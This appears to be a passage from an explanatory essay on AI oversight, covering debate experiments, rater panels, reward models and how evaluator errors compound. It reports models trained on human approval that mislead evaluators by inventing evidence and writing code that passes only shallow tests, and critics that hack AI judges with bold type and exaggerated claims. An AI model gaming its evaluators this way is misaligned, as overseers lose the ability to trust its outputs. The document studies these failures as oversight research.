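The debaters' own knowledge also matters. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, reports that models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold, and that the second speaker has an advantage when debaters take turns. Models had probably learned the right answers about COVID-19 and supersonic aircraft during training, which would have given the honest debater an edge. On an unprecedented question, the debaters may not know the answer, or both may believe the wrong one.

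The best comparison would test familiar contested topics and unfamiliar ones using the same procedure, the same debaters and similar judges. No published experiment appears to have done this, although a small one could have gone unnoticed. It is difficult partly because, as Carro and colleagues explain, the topics on which people hold the strongest beliefs, such as political ones, often have no agreed answer, so researchers can't tell whether a judge has become more accurate. COVID-19 was useful to Rahman and colleagues because it is an exception, a partisan subject with many claims that scientists have been able to check.

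### Several judges instead of one

If judges make different mistakes, combining their answers should help. Carro and colleagues tested this after the experiment by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. The right answer won in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, it won in 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the highest overall accuracy in any of their experiments with human judges.

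Part of the improvement comes from majority voting. If each of three independent judges is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is higher than p when p is above 50% and lower when p is below 50%. Individual judges in these groups improved from 46% to 59%, a gain of 13 points. The formula predicts that their majorities would improve from 44% to 63%, a gain of 19 points, which is very close to the real figures.

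Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in two more groups out of 72 than a simple vote did, both before and after the debate. This difference is too small to show that developers should give confident evaluators more say.

Even after the debate and with weighted votes, groups in which most people had started with the same wrong general belief were right only 44% of the time, compared with 86% for groups in which most people had started with the right one.

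Discussion did not help either. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after the debate and was 62% after the discussion, while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another version, each person talked with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54% to 57%, which could be due to chance, and confidence rose again.

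Companies could also replace people with AI judges, but the evidence for that is mixed. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as if it were one of their human judges, and it was right about 78% of the time after debates, compared with 70% for the people. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The high starting scores suggest that most of these models probably knew many of the answers beforehand, so the results are weak evidence of how AI judges would do on questions whose answers aren't in their training data.

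### When nobody argues the other side

In ordinary AI training, the evaluator usually has no opposing debater to point out mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on human approval affects evaluators by comparing the same model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model's answer about a long passage was right. They could see the passage but didn't have time to read it properly. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. Training the model made people approve its work more often, although the work hardly improved.

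| Task | Wrong verdicts before training | Wrong verdicts after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on judgements of similar answers | 43% | 59% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 41% | 48% |
| Programming | 31% | 46% |

People mostly erred by approving wrong answers. In the first version of the reading task, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. In the second, the figure rose from 47% to 70%. The trained model selected or invented supporting evidence and made consistent arguments for false conclusions. In the programming task, it wrote code that passed the simple tests people tended to run but failed harder ones. This is a form of judge hacking, in which a system wins approval by exploiting an evaluator's errors.

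None of these questions was political, and the evaluators had no side to defend. They made mistakes because they couldn't check enough in the time they had. The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers trained the model to pass only the two simplest tests as a way of imitating how people check code. The models were also small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. Still, the reading results show that a model can become more misleading when developers train it only on ordinary human preferences.

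Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, used a model that wasn't meant to mislead participants. They asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Few participants knew these subjects, and as a group they answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own. Participants then discussed each question with the model, knowing that it was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

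People's accuracy rose to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. The published figures imply that people were right about 82% of the time when the model was right and 38% when it was wrong. Some caught its mistakes, often by questioning it until it contradicted itself. But people lost more correct answers by rejecting the model when it was right than they gained by catching its mistakes.

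Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before talking to the model, much like a one-round debate. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but not overall. Such arguments can make people doubt a correct answer too. These participants' final probabilities were less well calibrated.

Participants in this experiment had little reason to prefer one answer about Lojban grammar to another, but they expected the model to usually be right. That belief was correct and raised their accuracy by 16 points, but it helped least on the questions where the model most needed checking. Looking for outside evidence didn't solve this problem in a second experiment, where people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

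## What the two kinds of error do to AI training and oversight

Developers often combine several raters' verdicts on the same answer, hoping that individual mistakes will cancel out. This can work on a contested topic, where raters from opposite camps lean in opposite directions. It can fail when a subject is new to everyone, because all the raters may rely on the same clue and make the same mistake.

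### Pooling nine verdicts

Suppose nine people vote on whether a claim is true, and the majority decides. The claim is true but goes against camp A. Each rater from camp A accepts it 45% of the time, each rater from camp B accepts it 85% of the time, and they all decide independently. If nine raters have the same chance p of being right, the chance that their majority is right is

P(at least 5 of 9 right) = Σ C(9, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(9 − k), for k = 5 to 9

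where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. With p = 0.45, the answer is 38%. On this kind of claim, a panel made up entirely of camp A is less reliable than any one of its members, because voting exaggerates whichever way most people lean.

The table adds a mixed panel, and assumes that the camps swap percentages on true claims that suit camp A.

| Who decides | True claim against camp A | True claim that suits camp A | Average |
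|---|---|---|---|
| One rater from camp A | 45% | 85% | 65% |
| Nine raters from camp A | 38% | 99% | 69% |
| Five from camp A, four from camp B | 81% | 89% | 85% |

Adding eight more raters from the same camp raises the average by only 4 points. Replacing four of the nine raters with people from the other camp raises it by another 16. The mixed panel does better because most of camp B already accepts the claim that camp A resists, so mixing wouldn't help with a claim that both camps tended to reject.

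If each rater is right 60% of the time about a claim on a new subject, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of nine raters is right 73% of the time and the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. But if all the raters judge by the same clue, such as confident technical wording, they will vote the same way, and the panel will be right 60% of the time whatever its size.

Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges a panel is worth when its members score answers and their errors are equally variable:

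effective number of judges = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Here J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent judges. Adding more judges helps little, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.5.

Recruiting evaluators from both parties makes their errors less correlated on a contested topic, but it won't help on a new subject if Democrats and Republicans are equally impressed by technical language.

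### What the model learns

Developers who fit a reward model don't usually take a majority vote. In the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the gap between two answers' scores depends on the share of raters who prefer each one:

r_true − r_false = ln(share preferring the true answer ÷ share preferring the false one)

If only camp A rates the answers and 45% prefer the true one, the gap is −0.20, so the false answer scores slightly higher. A panel with equal numbers from each camp would prefer the true answer 65% of the time, for a gap of +0.62. On a new subject, if a misleading clue makes 95% of raters prefer the false answer, the gap is −2.94. A shared mistake therefore trains the model toward the false answer much more strongly than a partisan one does, and few ratings contradict it.

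Balance also works only if both camps rate the same answer. In PRISM, people rated replies to their own messages, and a message about gun control can reveal its writer's politics. A model trained on such ratings could win approval from both camps by telling each what it wants to hear. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists this behavior, known as sycophancy, among the signs that current training methods produce shallow results. A company that recruited equal numbers of raters from each side would still reward sycophancy unless it also showed each answer to people who disagreed with the person who asked.

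### How training finds the judges' mistakes

Judge hacking can happen without an AI system intending to deceive anyone. During training, a model tries many ways of answering, and the ways that earn approval become more common. Random mistakes by raters mostly average out over thousands of answers, but consistent ones remain, so training reinforces whatever triggers them.

The raters' clue may have been sensible at first. Suppose confident technical wording picks out the true answer 60% of the time in human writing. Once the model learns that raters like this wording, it can use it in every answer, true or false. The clue then carries no information, and raters who rely on it will approve everything. A test of these raters on human writing would have overestimated how well they judge the trained model.

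Review can also leave behind the mistakes that are hardest to find. Suppose a draft contains 80 ordinary mistakes, of which reviewers catch 95%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Four ordinary mistakes and 18 subtle ones remain, so the subtle share rises from 20% to 82%. If the developer then rewards drafts in which reviewers find few mistakes, the model learns to avoid ordinary mistakes much more than subtle ones.

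Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen when AI agents do safety research, with errors concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Some may be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the AI system that it is being tested. A reviewer used to human colleagues might not think to check for that.

This is a prediction about future research agents, but simpler systems already show the basic effect. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after its training. When they trained another model on a more accurate reward, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the effect came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

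AI judges have the same problem. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. In a post of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in every set-up they tried, the judge's rewards kept rising while the model's true accuracy rose briefly and then fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept accuracy from falling, and closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's rewards and training on the correct answers.

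The critic then began to hack the judge too, using bold type and capital letters and insisting that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. The researchers limited the length of its visible arguments because accuracy had collapsed in early experiments without a limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that the limit might also keep the critic from explaining a subtle but real flaw.

Adding judges reduces the problem only as far as their errors differ. Afrin and Shihab analyse a system that writes K answers and submits the one with the highest average score. Under their assumptions, and leaving out any constant generosity towards all answers to a question, the winning answer's score will on average exceed its true quality by at most

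√(2v ln K), where v = σ² × (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J)

Here σ is the typical size of one judge's error, and v measures how much error remains after averaging. The table gives this limit for nine judges, in units of σ.

| Correlation between judges' errors | Best of 10 answers | Best of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

These figures are upper bounds, so the actual inflation may be smaller. But they show how a panel that seems adequate for judging one answer can become unreliable when a system searches many answers for the one the panel likes best.

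A developer can't tell from the panel's scores how much error its members share. If every judge gives an answer 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all of them overrated it equally. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can separate these cases without further assumptions. The developer needs an outside measure of quality, preferably two that work differently, such as an exact checker and a judge that played no part in training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also warns that varied judges may all prefer long answers or familiar phrasing, and recommends testing whether a trick that fools one judge also fools the others.

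### Remedies for partisan leanings

A company could exclude raters with strong beliefs about a topic, although on Stanovich's view it would have to repeat the screening for each topic. It might also lose the raters who know most, since people who have never formed a view on gun control may know little about it. Screening would not help on a new subject, because raters have no convictions about it and could still all be misled by the same clue.

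Balanced panels keep knowledgeable raters and let their leanings offset each other. They are probably the better remedy when the camps are known and both can judge the evidence reasonably well. They cost more because each answer needs several raters, and a close vote leaves the developer unsure whether the evidence is weak or the raters are partisan.

Giving confident raters more weight could undo the benefit. Suppose four raters from camp A and five from camp B judge the true claim that camp A tends to reject. With equal votes, the majority is right 89% of the time. If camp A feels more strongly and its votes count double, that falls to 73%. AISI's other suggestion, giving badly calibrated people less weight, would be safer, provided the developer measured their calibration on the same topic.

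Confidence also works poorly as a way to choose between human and AI answers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested rules that pick one or the other for each question, mostly according to how confident each side was. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the selected answers scored an average of 0.3 points lower than those from the better source alone. Carro and colleagues found that confidence-weighted votes did slightly better than simple ones after a debate, but that finding doesn't outweigh this one.

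### Remedies for shared weaknesses

When raters share a weakness, the most direct remedy is to add judges who make different mistakes. People can still serve as those judges for AI systems. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, which included factual puzzles, unsafe plans and signs of deception. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model 65.3%. On 12.7% of the questions, the people were right and the model was wrong, so accuracy would have been 78% if the correct answer had been chosen whenever either gave it. Errors were also less correlated between people and an AI model (0.41) than between two AI models (0.60).

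People can easily lose that independence when a model helps them. Shi and colleagues gave some people three possible answers from the model and others a version of the task that the model had divided into parts and partly filled in. On questions the model got wrong on its own, the accuracy of groups of three fell from about 36% without help to 21–22% with either kind. Their accuracy rose on questions the model got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the loss. The comparison wasn't randomised, so some of the difference may reflect who took part in each version.

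The same concern applies to whole fields of research. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* argues that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. If one AI model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, those groups would start making the same mistakes.

Searching for evidence can help with both partisan and shared errors, as it did for crowds judging news, but only when the evidence comes from a source other than the AI under review. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 people use the internet to check an AI model's answers. Half also received questions from the same model, meant to help them find mistakes, but they did no better overall. Shi and colleagues cite work in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's verdict. They also suggest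 recording a person's own answer before showing any advice. Both changes cost little and protect the independence that makes a human rater useful.

Dividing a question into checkable parts reduces the need for background knowledge, but the parts must be much easier than the whole. If a conclusion depends on five steps and people judge each correctly 90% of the time, they will get all five right 59% of the time. The parts can also omit what the question was meant to find out. Shi and colleagues report that in earlier work this approach failed completely at detecting deception. The smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI assistant was behaving suspiciously.

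Someone also has to combine the parts. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system isn't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. If each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption, it could be one in five. Reviewers who checked every paper carefully could still be far too confident if they wrongly treated the errors as independent.

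Formal checking, as with the machine-checked proofs, avoids both kinds of error in the steps it covers. But nobody can yet state "this AI system is safe" in a form that a proof checker could test.

### The case for studying judges first

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that researchers should find out how well people judge before relying on them to train advanced AI. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and admit a bias might reach answers they couldn't have found alone, but one who welcomes misleading evidence would reward debaters for supplying it. Debate may help only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, and do harm if it is below.

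AI systems couldn't yet hold a serious debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters as well as judges. In one informal trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated a question in front of a layperson, and one of them lied. The layperson believed the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, not a prior belief about the answer. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding and so never corrected it. In a later trial, the judge could ask questions throughout.

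Irving and Askell also hoped to find "superjudges", by analogy with superforecasters. One way is to look for people whose verdicts match those of other judges, or of people who have had more time. On a new subject, matching other judges could select people who share the common mistake. Irving and Askell accept that researchers need questions with known answers to test whether any such filter works.

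AISI builds on this agenda in its research questions. It asks whether discussion improves ratings, which questions people should put to a model to expose its mistakes, and whether people ignore AI assistants or follow them too readily. It also asks whether raters should spend more time on each answer, which would mean fewer ratings. AISI wants to study human auditors who look for rare bad behaviour in material that is nearly all fine, where it is hard to keep paying attention. These auditors may also be unfamiliar with the code, and could miss a problem without having any opinion about it.

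Researchers no longer need human debaters because AI systems can now debate, but most of these questions about judges remain open. The strongest reason to give them lower priority is that people may soon judge few answers directly. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply most training rewards, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results. But auditors also make judgements, and an auditor who favours confident writing, as the AI judge does, won't notice that a model has exploited this bias.

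### Do results on familiar disputes carry over?

Researchers like to test oversight methods on subjects such as COVID-19 because they can check whether the answers are correct. There are reasons to expect the results to apply to other subjects. Irving and Askell note that expertise often fails to transfer between subjects, but think that skill at evaluating arguments might. Someone who notices that a debater has dodged a question about vaccines may also notice it in a debate about supersonic aircraft. Debate corrected wrong answers at similar rates in the COVID-19 experiment and in the one on little-known developments, which weakly supports this. Contested topics are also a demanding test in one respect, because judges have to overcome their own convictions.

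The opposing argument is that a test can measure only the errors that occur in it. A method might succeed on questions about COVID-19 by getting people to consider the other side's evidence. That wouldn't help when they have no side and can't tell good evidence from bad. On an unprecedented question, the debaters might not know the answer either.

Recchia and colleagues found another way a test can mislead. They reanalysed an experiment in which people working with an AI model answered factual questions better than the people or the model did alone. On these questions, people were right more often when they exchanged fewer messages with the model, and did best when they exchanged none. Some of the success may therefore have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the model. That strategy produces good scores as long as people know things the model doesn't,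 but it provides no check on questions that only the model can answer.

The objections seem stronger for shared weaknesses than for partisan ones. If a method reduces the gap between camps on several contested topics, it will probably reduce it on the next topic that divides the same camps. But that result is only weak evidence about whether people could spot a false claim that sounds convincing to everyone. A method's failures are just as hard to generalise from, because one that can't shift firm convictions about vaccines might work well on people without firm convictions.

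Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure how well a method carries over to a task that nobody can mark. They suggest using research problems that scientists solved after an AI model's training data ends, so that answers exist but neither the model nor a suitably chosen judge has seen them. Such problems are closer to unprecedented questions than a test on COVID-19 is, although this approach favours problems that people were able to solve.

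### When a new question acquires sides

A new question can also become familiar and contested while a company is still using its raters' verdicts. Research on this during AI training seems to be lacking, but COVID-19 became partisan within months, and ten days after first reading about carbon nanotubes, the voters judged evidence in line with their new opinions.

Suppose each of the nine raters is right about a new subject 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Then the subject becomes political. The raters learn nothing more about it, but they now demand more evidence for unwelcome claims and less for welcome ones. They accept 40% of the true claims that go against their side and 77% of those that suit it.

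| Panel | Right before the split | Right after the split |
|---|---|---|
| Nine raters, all from what becomes one camp | 73% | 62% |
| Nine raters, five from one camp and four from the other | 73% | 71% |

The figures after the split are averages over equal numbers of welcome and unwelcome claims. The one-sided panel loses most of the benefit of voting, while the mixed panel loses almost none. A company that had no reason to balance its raters politically when the subject was new would need to once the public took sides, but it might not know their politics.

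Agreement among raters would be a poor guide to this change. If the raters had all been following the same misleading clue, they would have agreed completely before the split and disagreed after it. The developer might then conclude that the labels had got worse, when the dispute had exposed an old mistake. The earlier labels would also still be in the training data, and they would look more reliable than the new ones. Developers could guard against this by recording when each label was made and having people from both camps re-rate a sample of the old answers.

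If the model has spent months giving one answer to an undisputed question, and that answer becomes one party's position, the other party may see the model as partisan. Some raters would then mark down its answers because of their source, even where the evidence hadn't changed. Under the Bayesian account of source trust, these raters could be reasoning correctly, but the developer would be training the model on their opinion of it as well as their opinion of the evidence.
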